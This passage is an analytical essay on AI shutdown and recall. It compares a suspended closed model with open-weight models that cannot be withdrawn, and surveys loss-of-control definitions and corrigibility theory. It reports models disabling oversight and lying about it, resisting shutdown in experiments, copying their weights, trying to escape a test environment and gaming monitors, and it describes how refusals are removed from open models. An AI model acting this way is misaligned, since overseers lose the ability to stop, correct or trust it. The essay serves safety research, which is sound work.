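Dependence in government and industry could be more serious. According to Anthropic, US national security agencies use Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. An official who wanted to switch it off mid-operation would have to weigh the model's faults against the harm the operation was meant to prevent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still struggle to do so because they have no workable alternative. They suggest keeping independent fallback systems and staff who can do the work without the model, and rehearsing the changeover.

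The best time to stop a model is therefore soon after release. But many faults are found only after a lot of people have used the model, and by then more people depend on it. Amazon's researchers happened to find one in the first three days.

### Will anyone notice in time?

Anthropic says that it, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic, reported a way past them that neither Anthropic nor the government had noticed. Anthropic considered the finding minor and would not have withdrawn the model over it, but the government treated it as a problem.

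An operator can detect misuse only if it can see how people use the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that with earlier Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, customers' requests and the models' answers stayed inside Amazon's systems and Anthropic never saw them. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic insisted on receiving this data and keeping it for 30 days, with human review, to detect new kinds of attack.

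Some customers strongly disliked this. One German user called it a "deal breaker", and another worried about the legal position of health records. Customers with the most sensitive data have the strongest reasons to refuse monitoring, and a hidden problem in their use of a model could go unnoticed the longest. The Pentagon's classified networks are the extreme case, since Anthropic says it cannot see what happens on them.

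An operator can notice a model's misbehaviour too late to stop it, even when the operator is the one using the model. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories learned only afterwards that their own agents had intruded on other organisations' computers.

Once someone has noticed a problem, deciding what to do also takes time. About a day passed between Amazon's call on Thursday evening and the end of Willison's access on Friday night, and most of it was spent arguing. The last stage, from the written order to the cut-off, took 4 hours and 38 minutes, long enough for a program sending Fable 5 one request a second to make almost 17,000 requests. The shutdown itself seems to have been fast, since Willison's script got a normal answer and then an error about a minute later. The delay probably came from deciding what to do and coordinating with partners, although Anthropic hasn't explained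 it.

Automation could shorten this. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, but it also produces more false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers already work this way for single requests, and its new one blocks more harmless coding work than the old one did. A false alarm that shut down a whole model would affect every customer at once, so an operator would want to set the threshold for a shutdown much higher.

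### Why the effects can outlast the model

Suppose that on 10 June a company asked Fable 5 to write a program that changes the company's prices every night. The program doesn't need Fable 5 to run, so it would have kept running, with any mistakes it contained, after Anthropic disabled the model two days later.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. In the pricing example, the model had already finished its part. In other cases, the model is still involved but can be replaced. AWS advertised Fable 5 for long tasks without human intervention, and customers can set up their software to switch to another model when the first is unavailable. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, and an agent that followed this advice automatically could have continued the same task from its saved notes, though perhaps less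 well.

Shutting down a model also doesn't reverse decisions people have already made based on its output. If a bank has wrongly turned down a loan this way, someone still has to find and correct the error separately. Shutdown does prevent new errors, which may be most of the benefit when a model is making thousands of decisions a day.

A sudden stop can also do damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave some patients' records in the old one and some in the new. The hospital would be better off if the agent finished the current batch first, or if staff had a tested way to undo the move. Operators therefore have reason to plan how a system will stop before they put it to work, and sometimes to accept a stop that takes a few minutes longer.

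To end a process that a model began, somebody needs to know what the model did and have control over the things it affected. They may have to cancel passwords, halt programs on other companies' servers and warn people who received false information. The 30 days of data that Anthropic kept for Fable 5 would let it trace at least some of what the model had produced, but wouldn't give it control over those outputs. The exploit code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers is an ordinary file, so after 12 June whoever had it could still run it, copy it or send it to somebody else. If the model had managed to copy its own weights to an outside server, which would depend partly on its capability, whoever had those weights could do the same with them.

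## Is a model that cannot be recalled out of control?

A model that cannot be recalled is usually not out of control in the sense most AI researchers give the phrase. Everyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off their own copy. OpenAI can't stop the hospital's copy of gpt-oss-20b, but the hospital's technician can, so it seems odd to call that copy out of control. The strongest objection to the argument about open models is that publication transfers control from the developer to the holders, so control isn't lost. This is true of each copy, but the developer also gives up the power to end all use of the model, and no holder gains that power.

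### What the holders gain

Holders of a model's weights gain real control over it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build fully open search agents, points out that an organisation can keep using and training a model it has downloaded, whatever the developer does next. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June. Rebuilding a model with different data requires materials beyond the weights that the developer may have withheld, but a hospital with downloaded weights can stop its copy without them.

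Other descriptions of open models are also consistent with the objection. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use open-weight models without control "by the initial developer", which does not rule out control by somebody else. Tse and colleagues write that release "decentralizes" the means of control and moves them downstream.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This general definition makes the objection more precise. On this definition, control always belongs to a particular party, and one party can have it in a situation where another has lost it. If the goal is to stop the hospital's copy, the hospital has control and OpenAI doesn't.

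Before publication, OpenAI could have ended all use of gpt-oss-20b by deleting its own files. Today neither OpenAI, the hospital, nor any other holder can do that. Each holder can shut down its own copy or make more, but has no control over the copies other people hold.

The holders could still end all use of the model if every one of them agreed to. For a popular model, this would mean finding and persuading thousands of strangers, which is the same problem as recalling it.

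### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in whose control has to fail. Suppose the hospital's copy of the model summarises patients' notes when staff ask, and stops when the technician tells it to. Most definitions clearly exclude this case from loss of control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition of loss of control in the original 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the first half but change the second to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The hospital's copy meets neither definition, because the technician controls it. OpenAI's position does resemble the second half, since OpenAI cannot regain the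 power to withdraw the model, and this may be why people confuse a model that cannot be recalled with one that is out of control.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) similarly requires that a system be outside "effective human or automated control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected several more definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Two of them, from the first Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and a 2025 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also concern systems outside human control. RAND, a research organisation, describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended consequences. The Gladstone Action Plan describes a system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact. A program that summarises notes on request doesn't meet any of these definitions.

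The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model diverging from its authorised constraints until the human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired outcomes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a fuller version, in which the operator also can't return the system to an earlier safe state. The hospital is the operator here, and its technician could restore that state by reloading the original file.

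Three definitions are harder to apply:

- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. OpenAI can't steer the hospital's copy, and if the hospital fine-tunes it, OpenAI may not be able to predict it either. Read literally, this covers almost any popular open-weight model, including copies that obey their users perfectly.
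- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If "a model" means a running system, the hospital still has this ability. If it means every copy, humans lost the ability soon after the release. The Code's examples of causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which suggests that its drafters had a running system in mind.
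- A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had earlier written to Meta about LLaMA, includes systems that operate beyond the scope their "designers or operators" intended. If OpenAI never intended gpt-oss-20b for medical notes, the hospital's ordinary use might qualify. This is probably an accident of drafting, because Stix and colleagues show that most of the bill's other conditions concern systems that break their rules or subvert oversight.

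Eight of these eleven definitions exclude release alone, and the other three include it only on a literal reading. This doesn't settle much, because an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and people outside AI use the phrase differently. In the nuclear industry, according to Stix and colleagues, it can refer to losing a licensed radioactive source. In that sense, people can lose control of something without meeting any resistance, simply by no longer having it. That is a fair description of Meta's position after LLaMA leaked, but it fits a deliberate release less well, because the developer chose to give the file away.

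Researchers who write about open models tend to treat the models' irreversible spread as a misuse problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does this and puts loss of control under a separate heading, with the oversight of AI development inside companies. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

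Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* notes that researchers can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened. They would therefore have little evidence today even if open release made it more likely.

### Resistance, persistence and self-copying

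A model can stay in use because it resists shutdown, because people keep copies of it, or because it copies itself. These three cases are easy to confuse because in each one somebody tries to stop the model and fails.

Resistance is a model's behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A closed model could also behave this way on its developer's own servers.

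A model can remain available without protecting itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures and has no means of protecting itself, but it remained available after Runway deleted it because people reposted it. Reposting can also keep a model available for decades even if it stops as soon as its user presses a key.

Self-copying has the same result as persistence, except that the model itself makes the copies. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models still couldn't reliably complete key steps of real self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. That judgement may be out of date, since AI laboratories' own agents broke into other organisations' computers later in the year.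 If a closed model did copy itself out, its developer would be in the same position as if the weights had been stolen.

The argument about open models concerns whether they persist, not how they behave, so evidence that models are becoming more or less likely to resist shutdown doesn't affect it.

Persistence could still make the other two problems worse. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests that governments could respond to an AI working against human control by first containing it, cutting off the data centres, networks or power it depends on, and then eliminating it before restoring those services. He warns that such a system might have installed dormant clones on scattered devices, ready to restart when the containment ends. If a model's weights have been published, people have already downloaded dormant copies to scattered devices. Even if responders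 eliminated every running instance, they would have to assume that somebody could start another.

### The argument restated

The argument can be made without the word "control". The same premises about copies imply that no party can end all use of a published model, although each holder can stop the instances it runs.

This conclusion is weaker than "open models are out of control". It could be true of a model that has never harmed anyone and whose holders are all responsible. It also doesn't mean that an AI has taken power from people. Chin and colleagues make the related point that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it.

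Capability doesn't appear in the argument, so in principle a model of any strength could be on either side of the line:

| | A known group of holders could end all use | Nobody can end all use |
|---|---|---|
| **Among the most capable of its time** | Claude Fable 5, as far as anyone has disclosed | Probably empty at the very top; DeepSeek R1 came close in January 2025 |
| **Well below the most capable** | Flamingo, a 2022 Google model that outsiders can't use | gpt-oss-20b |

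The argument relies on comparing Fable 5 with gpt-oss-20b, because Fable 5 is the stronger model and is also the one that a few companies could still delete. A modest model can be recallable too. To end all use of Flamingo, for example, Google would presumably only have to find and delete the copies on its own machines.

The top right cell is nearly empty because leading developers have mostly kept their strongest models closed, and nothing in the argument implies that they will continue to. Bengio and colleagues report that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks when DeepSeek released it, and that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A leading developer could add a model to the cell at any time by publishing its weights, as could someone who stole the weights and published them.

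A single ranking also doesn't show differences between skills, and a model that is modest overall can still be close to the top in the skill that worries people most. According to Zhang, OpenAI found before release that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

### When it matters that nobody can end all use

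Losing these powers often doesn't matter much. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the strongest models, but they consider the loss acceptable for models of low capability, because an altered copy of such a model can do only limited harm.

Even with a more dangerous model, recall is only a means of preventing harm. Chin and colleagues argue that losing control at one level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one. If a government can't recall a model that helps people design pathogens, it could still require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. Effective enough screening would achieve most of what the government wanted from a recall. The ability to end all use of a model matters most when no such substitute is good enough.

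#### Misuse

A model can be dangerous because someone who misuses it has complete control of it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping with biological weapons, and that other developers are about to publish the weights of similarly capable models.

The value of a partial recall depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon, and some help when an experiment fails, needs one copy and very little computing power. Deleting 99.9% of the copies does not stop that person if theirs survives. Someone who uses the model to talk to a million people at once in an automated fraud needs many instances and a lot of hardware, so the fraud is easier to find and to disrupt without a full recall.

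#### A flaw found late

Most holders of a faulty model would probably want to fix it or stop using it. Suppose researchers discover that gpt-oss-20b sometimes leaves drug allergies out of its summaries. A hospital using the model would want to know, and would switch it off voluntarily. But OpenAI would have difficulty warning everyone who needs to know, because it has no complete list of them.

The transfer objection is strongest here, because the people who now control the model want to use it well. Reaching the hospitals matters much more than recovering every copy. But some hospitals won't hear the news, and their patients would have been safer if one company could have changed the model for everyone.

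Some flaws are also hard to see, so a holder who can stop the model may have no obvious reason to. Tse and colleagues give the example of a model that can game the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes. They classify this as a risk of accidents, while Bengio and colleagues connect it with loss of control.

#### A holder who won't stop

Someone might run a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, and refuse to turn it off. Under the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, this isn't yet loss of control because that person could still shut the model down, but the distinction matters little to the people the model harms.

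Bengio and colleagues suggest that a person might let an AI escape human control out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. The users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o couldn't run it themselves because they didn't have its weights. People equally attached to an open-weight model could keep it running regardless of what its developer had discovered about it.

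If the model then spread to machines that the holder couldn't reach, the holder too would lose the ability to stop it. That would be loss of control in the strict sense. Bengio and colleagues say this would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the model the opportunity. Publishing a model doesn't give it the capabilities or the propensity, although a holder may add to either by fine-tuning. But publishing lets every holder choose the deployment, including what the model can access and what it may do without permission. So release can make loss of control more likely, but it isn't itself an example of it.

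### Open models or laboratories?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much attention open models deserve. Those most worried about them say there is no plan for preventing loss of control over these models. Research on keeping AI systems under control mostly assumes that whoever runs the system wants to keep control and will take basic precautions. Anyone can run a model with published weights, including people who take no precautions. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, and OpenAI could have cut it off because it depended on OpenAI's hosted models. A model's developer couldn't do the same to a stronger agent running on downloaded weights.

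Many researchers worry more about the laboratories than about open models. Laboratories have the most capable systems first, so dangerous behaviour should appear there before open models are capable of it. The laboratory could then warn everyone else, and the stronger closed systems could help defend against weaker open ones.

Those who are worried reply that this depends on several things going right. A laboratory would have to notice the problem and disclose it, and there is no agreed standard for what evidence would justify a warning. Other developers would then have to stop publishing, or governments would have to make them. A lead of less than a year leaves very little time for countries that distrust one another to negotiate rules. Enforcing a ban on files that people already have might also require surveillance of private computers on a scale that few people would accept.

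Some who study control reply that they can develop methods for careful companies without assuming that everyone will be careful. They think the world is safer if the most powerful developers control their systems, even when others don't, because those systems can be used for defence. This seems reasonable for cyberattacks, where a defender with a better model can find and fix weaknesses first. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a set of instructions.

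Measuring the lead on the day a model comes out can also be misleading, because developers keep finding ways to get more from existing weights. For example, they have taught some older open models to reason through problems at length, using training methods that weren't available when those models were released. Releasing weights lets people apply methods discovered later, so a model that seems safely behind the frontier may become more capable.

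The case for watching the laboratories first is fairly strong, because loss of control requires advanced capabilities and the laboratories have them earliest. A developer also cannot recall published weights, so a warning from a laboratory is most useful before anyone publishes a model with the same fault.

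## Does the ability to be shut down belong to the model or to its deployment?

The ability to be shut down belongs to the model and its deployment together. Whether somebody can shut a model down depends on who is trying, which copies they want to stop and where those copies run. If the model can interfere, it also depends on how the model behaves. Researchers who study resistance to shutdown mostly look at the model's behaviour and assume that the person giving the order can deliver it, while safety engineers mostly look at the arrangement around the model. OpenAI can't stop the hospital's copy of gpt-oss-20b however obedient the model is, but obedience matters when someone stops a model by asking it to stop.

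### Shutdown as a trait of the agent

Much of the theory starts from corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues described in 2015 as an AI agent's willingness to accept correction from people. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tell someone. It preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down, even if it modifies itself or builds new agents.

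All four describe how the agent treats people who already have some power over it. An agent can't repair a shutdown button that doesn't exist or preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down if they no longer have that ability. OpenAI gave up that ability itself when it published gpt-oss-20b.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a narrower version that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2024. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition, a useless agent that switched itself off at the first opportunity might qualify.

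Thornley also proved that an agent which cares only about outcomes will tend to interfere with the button. As an illustration, take an agent that values the future at 10 if it keeps running and at 6 if someone presses the button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely:

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
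| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 8 |
| Tries to prevent a press | 10% | 9.6 |
| Tries to press the button itself | 90% | 6.4 |

This agent will try to keep the button from being pressed. If it expected to do better switched off, it would press the button itself. Thornley's theorem depends on six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, not on these numbers. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button, apart from any effects of doing so.

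Thorstad objects that people usually ask an agent to shut down before they press a button, and that the request gives the agent information. Suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing to run will probably end badly, so it now values running at 3 instead of 10. Preventing a press is then worth 3.3 to the agent and pressing the button is worth 5.7, so it would rather be off. An agent might also care about respecting people's requests, and would then mind having tampered with the button.

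Thorstad therefore replaces the button with a request. He also ties the problem to specified circumstances, because the right response to a request may differ between situations. He focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In principle, the circumstances could also include who is asking and whose machine the model is running on, but Thorstad doesn't use them that way, and his agent always receives the request.

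### What the obedience formula measures

Carey and Everitt give the most exact account of obedience. An agent is obedient if

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here π is the agent's policy, the way it chooses its actions. H is the person's instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. S = 0 means that the system and any further agents it created have shut down. The term do(H = 0) means setting the instruction to "shut down" regardless of what the person would otherwise have said. The formula requires that if the person asks for a shutdown, for any reason, the system is certain to shut down.

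The "do" matters because an agent can avoid disobeying by preventing requests to stop. Carey and Everitt give the example of a highly capable chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. If it persuades every user to stay, nobody asks it to stop, so it never disobeys a request. The formula can still identify a chatbot that would have ignored a request, because it covers what the chatbot would do if it received one.

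Obeying requests to stop isn't enough. Suppose a conversation is worth +1 to half of a chatbot's users and −1 to the rest, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot obeys users and doesn't influence their decision, those who benefit continue and the rest stop, so the average benefit is 1/2. If it persuades everyone to stay, the average benefit falls to 0, even if it would have obeyed any request to stop.

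Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. The agent has to ensure that the person is vigilant, which means that the person asks for a shutdown whenever it would leave them better off, given what they know and how the agent will actually behave:

E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0

U is the benefit to the person, U_{S=0} is the benefit if the system shuts down, and pa^H is the information the person has when deciding. The agent must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the person worse off on average than a neutral level of zero. This requirement stops an agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable. A model can become hard to give up without any such strategy, as GPT-4o did.

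An agent that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent does no harm on average. But they define a shutdown problem as one in which a path already runs from the person's request, through the agent's decision, to the shutdown. The hospital's technician has such a path to the hospital's copy, but OpenAI doesn't, so OpenAI's requests wouldn't change the chance of a shutdown, however often it made them. OpenAI's situation falls outside the definition, so it isn't a counterexample to the theory.

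Carey and Everitt also allow for a request that shuts the system down directly, overriding its decision, as when somebody pulls the plug on a robot. The obedience formula then holds whatever the robot would have preferred. They call shutdown instructability "a joint property of the agent and human", because an agent has it only in relation to a particular person and interaction. Although their account was written to describe how an agent should behave, the result depends partly on who gives the instruction.

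### Shutdown as a feature of the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like ordinary marketing, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model isn't given. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

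They write mostly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, agrees that some safety measures belong in the wider system but defends others that act on the model itself.

Neither piece is about shutdown, but the argument applies fairly well to recalling a model. A model that writes a phishing email doesn't have the information to recognise the harm. Similarly, the hospital's copy of gpt-oss-20b has no power over the copies on other people's machines, and OpenAI could not have given it that power through training.

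Engineers held a similar view long before language models. Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor and a leading figure in system safety, told MIT News that aerospace engineers created the approach in the 1950s for intercontinental missiles. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her principle that "safety is a system property, not a component property". On this view, accidents often come from the way parts interact, even when each part works as intended.

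The safety of software can depend on the hardware around it, so it cannot always be judged from the code alone. For example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20. Faults in that software had hurt nobody on the Therac-20 because separate hardware prevented a dangerous dose. The makers of the Therac-25 relied on software for that protection, and several patients died of overdoses.

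McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two traditions of safety assessment in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers who assess a self-driving car consider the roads and speed limits it will meet, which the paper calls downstream safety. Researchers who assess the most advanced AI models usually work upstream, on traits they can examine without a specific use in mind, such as a model's ability to evade human control. That ability makes sense as an upstream trait because a laboratory can test for it before release, but whether anyone will have control over the model in the first place depends on the deployment.

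### Same weights, different deployment

Running the same weights somewhere else is one way to find out what the deployment contributes. The release of Mistral Large 4, a Mistral AI model with about a trillion parameters, comes close to such a test. Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026. It planned to make the model publicly available on 27 October, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

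The published weights had three more weeks of training than those behind the preview, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral had said when it launched the preview that training was still going on, as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported. A comparison of early October with November would therefore involve a different model as well as a different deployment.

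Mistral offers Large 4 as a service, presumably using the same weights it published, which other people run on their own machines. Mistral could shut down its service at any time, but a bank that had downloaded the model could keep running its copy, and Mistral would have no way to stop it. Because both copies have the same weights, the model's behaviour can't explain why Mistral can stop one and not the other.

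Mistral's power over other people's copies depends on who holds them. Its licence lets holders use and retrain the model commercially, but anyone offering it as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence. Mistral could probably use that requirement to make a law-abiding hosting company stop, at least if the company had no such licence. It has much less leverage over a bank that uses the model internally, and almost none over a criminal group. The model's size somewhat limits who can run it, because all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, far more than most people have at home.

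Mistral presents this loss of power as an advantage. the-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that the company stresses that nobody can centrally cut off access to open weights. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, customers have good reason to want that. It would also hinder a regulator who had found a serious flaw in the model.

The gap seen with Google's Gemma 3 also appears when Mistral retires an older model. Mistral's documentation (2025) lists the hosted version of Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, as deprecated from 31 October 2026, but Mistral had already published the model's weights under a permissive licence.

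### Same deployment, different model

The opposite test keeps the deployment fixed and changes the model. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told them that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

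OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to prefer being shut down, which makes the resistance less alarming. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The task, script and instruction were the same for all three models, so the difference came from the models.

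The shutdown script worked only if the model let it run. Since the researchers controlled the experiment, they could presumably have closed the program from outside in every case, whatever Grok 4 did. When a shutdown mechanism depends on something the model can affect, the model's disposition determines whether the mechanism works.

The experiment also suggests that a disposition isn't fixed by the weights alone. When the researchers told Grok 4 that compliance took priority over any other instruction, its rate of resistance fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they were told either exactly how to shut themselves down or that a more capable system would replace them. Whoever runs the model writes these instructions, so part of what looks like the model's character comes from the deployment.

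In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that if near-optimal agents shut down in one setting, a small enough change to that setting delays shutdown very little. They model an agent as moving between states, some of which are "safe" states that it can't leave, such as being switched off. Suppose that in one setting every agent whose performance is within a margin ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within ε/2 of the best possible will then reach one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average.

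The proof has to exclude agents that "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like being off, except that they can leave it. If a change of setting creates such a state, even a tiny change can turn an agent that reliably stops into one that never does. For language models, Gunter and colleagues instead prove a limit on how quickly the chance of shutting down can fall as inputs move away from those used in testing.

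These results are more useful to the developer of a closed model, who can try to keep the deployment close to the test conditions. The holder of an open-weight model can give it new tools, a long-term memory and instructions that the developer never tried, and the developer has no way to limit those changes.

### Two conditions

Both tests change the answer, so shutdownability is a relation between a party, a set of copies, a deployment and a model. A party can shut down a set of instances and keep them stopped if two things are true:

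- The party has reach over the hardware running those instances, and over the copies from which someone could restart them.
- Wherever the model could interfere with the shutdown, it doesn't.

| Who is trying to stop what | Does the party have reach? | Could the model interfere? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's technician, gpt-oss-20b on the hospital's server | Yes | No, it only summarises notes | The technician can stop it |
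| Mistral, its own Large 4 service | Yes | Possibly, but Mistral runs the machines | Mistral can stop it |
| Mistral, Large 4 on a criminal group's server | No | It makes no difference | Mistral can't stop it |
| Researchers using only their script, Grok 4 told to comply | Only through the script | Yes | The script failed 72% of the time |
| The same researchers, closing the program | Yes | Probably not | They could presumably stop it |

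Shutting down a model always requires reach, while non-resistance matters only when the model has an opportunity to interfere. A party with enough reach can sometimes stop a model even if it misbehaves. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, according to Cybernews. He said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. He gave no details in that report, and leaving a test environment isn't the same as resisting shutdown. But if his account is right, Mistral's control of the machines made up for the model's bad behavior.

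Anyone who runs the published version of a model has to provide their own safeguards. Mistral warned users that the safeguards on its own interface don't come with the weights. A bank running the model can build replacements, or it can carelessly connect the model to the internet without any.

### Holders can retrain the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut down the copies other people run. Publication also makes it less certain that a copy will accept shutdown, because anyone with the weights can change how the model behaves. Even if the developer trained the released model to accept shutdown every time, a retrained copy might not.

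The best evidence that people make such changes comes from another trained behavior, refusing harmful requests. In 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models from which users had removed refusals by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models in November 2025 by searching for two common labels for models without safeguards. The two sources counted different sets of models, so the smaller figure in 2026 doesn't mean the number has fallen.

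These counts are of listings, several of which may be versions of the same original model, and many may have hardly any users. The number of private modifications is unknown. Still, a tenfold increase in about two years suggests that removing a safeguard has become routine. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. That figure isn't reliable for copies that other people have altered.

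None of these sources gives a count of models that people have retrained to resist shutdown, and accepting shutdown is a different behavior from refusing a request. But developers train models to do both, and there is no obvious reason why one behavior should survive retraining much better than the other. Researchers are working on training that is harder to undo, so far with limited success.

A holder also needs a motive. The hospital has good reason to want a model that stops when its technician tells it to, and most holders probably do too. But someone running an automated fraud might prefer agents that keep going when a hosting company tries to shut them down, and someone devoted to an AI companion might want the same out of affection.

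Performance could be a more common motive. Thorstad discusses an attempt by Cullen and colleagues (2026) to train simple agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that extends the game. The researchers score an agent's neutrality by how evenly its choices are spread across the possible game lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores the maximum of 1, and one that always picks the longer game scores 0.

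The neutral agents did nearly as well as possible for the length of game they played. But an ordinary agent presses the button whenever a longer game offers more coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it can grow without limit as the longer game offers more coins. A developer may decide to accept this loss, but someone who holds the weights, wants a more productive agent and sees no danger could train the neutrality away.

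These are tiny artificial worlds, and a practical method might involve a much smaller loss. The incentive would matter even if the loss were small, because only some holders need to act on it.

### A stop switch inside the file

A developer might try to keep some power to shut a model down by building that ability into the model itself. It could train the model to stop when it received a particular signal, wherever it was running. The developer could then stop copies on machines it didn't control, for as long as whoever held the weights left that behaviour in place.

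Something like this happened by accident with WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and demanded payment to release them. Whenever WannaCry started on a new machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about ten dollars without realising what this would do. New infections then largely stopped causing damage, but files that were already encrypted stayed encrypted.

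Hutchins didn't know where the infected computers were and had no authority over them, but he could stop the program on machines worldwide because every unaltered copy checked the same address. The developer of an open-weight model would want roughly this ability, and the example shows that a switch inside a file can be very effective.

WannaCry also shows the weakness of such a switch. Within days, other people were circulating edited versions. One checked a different address, which another researcher registered. Another had the check disabled, so registering an address couldn't stop it. Luckily, the part of that version that encrypted files didn't work. The original switch also failed on computers that couldn't reach the address on the internet but could still spread WannaCry across an internal network.

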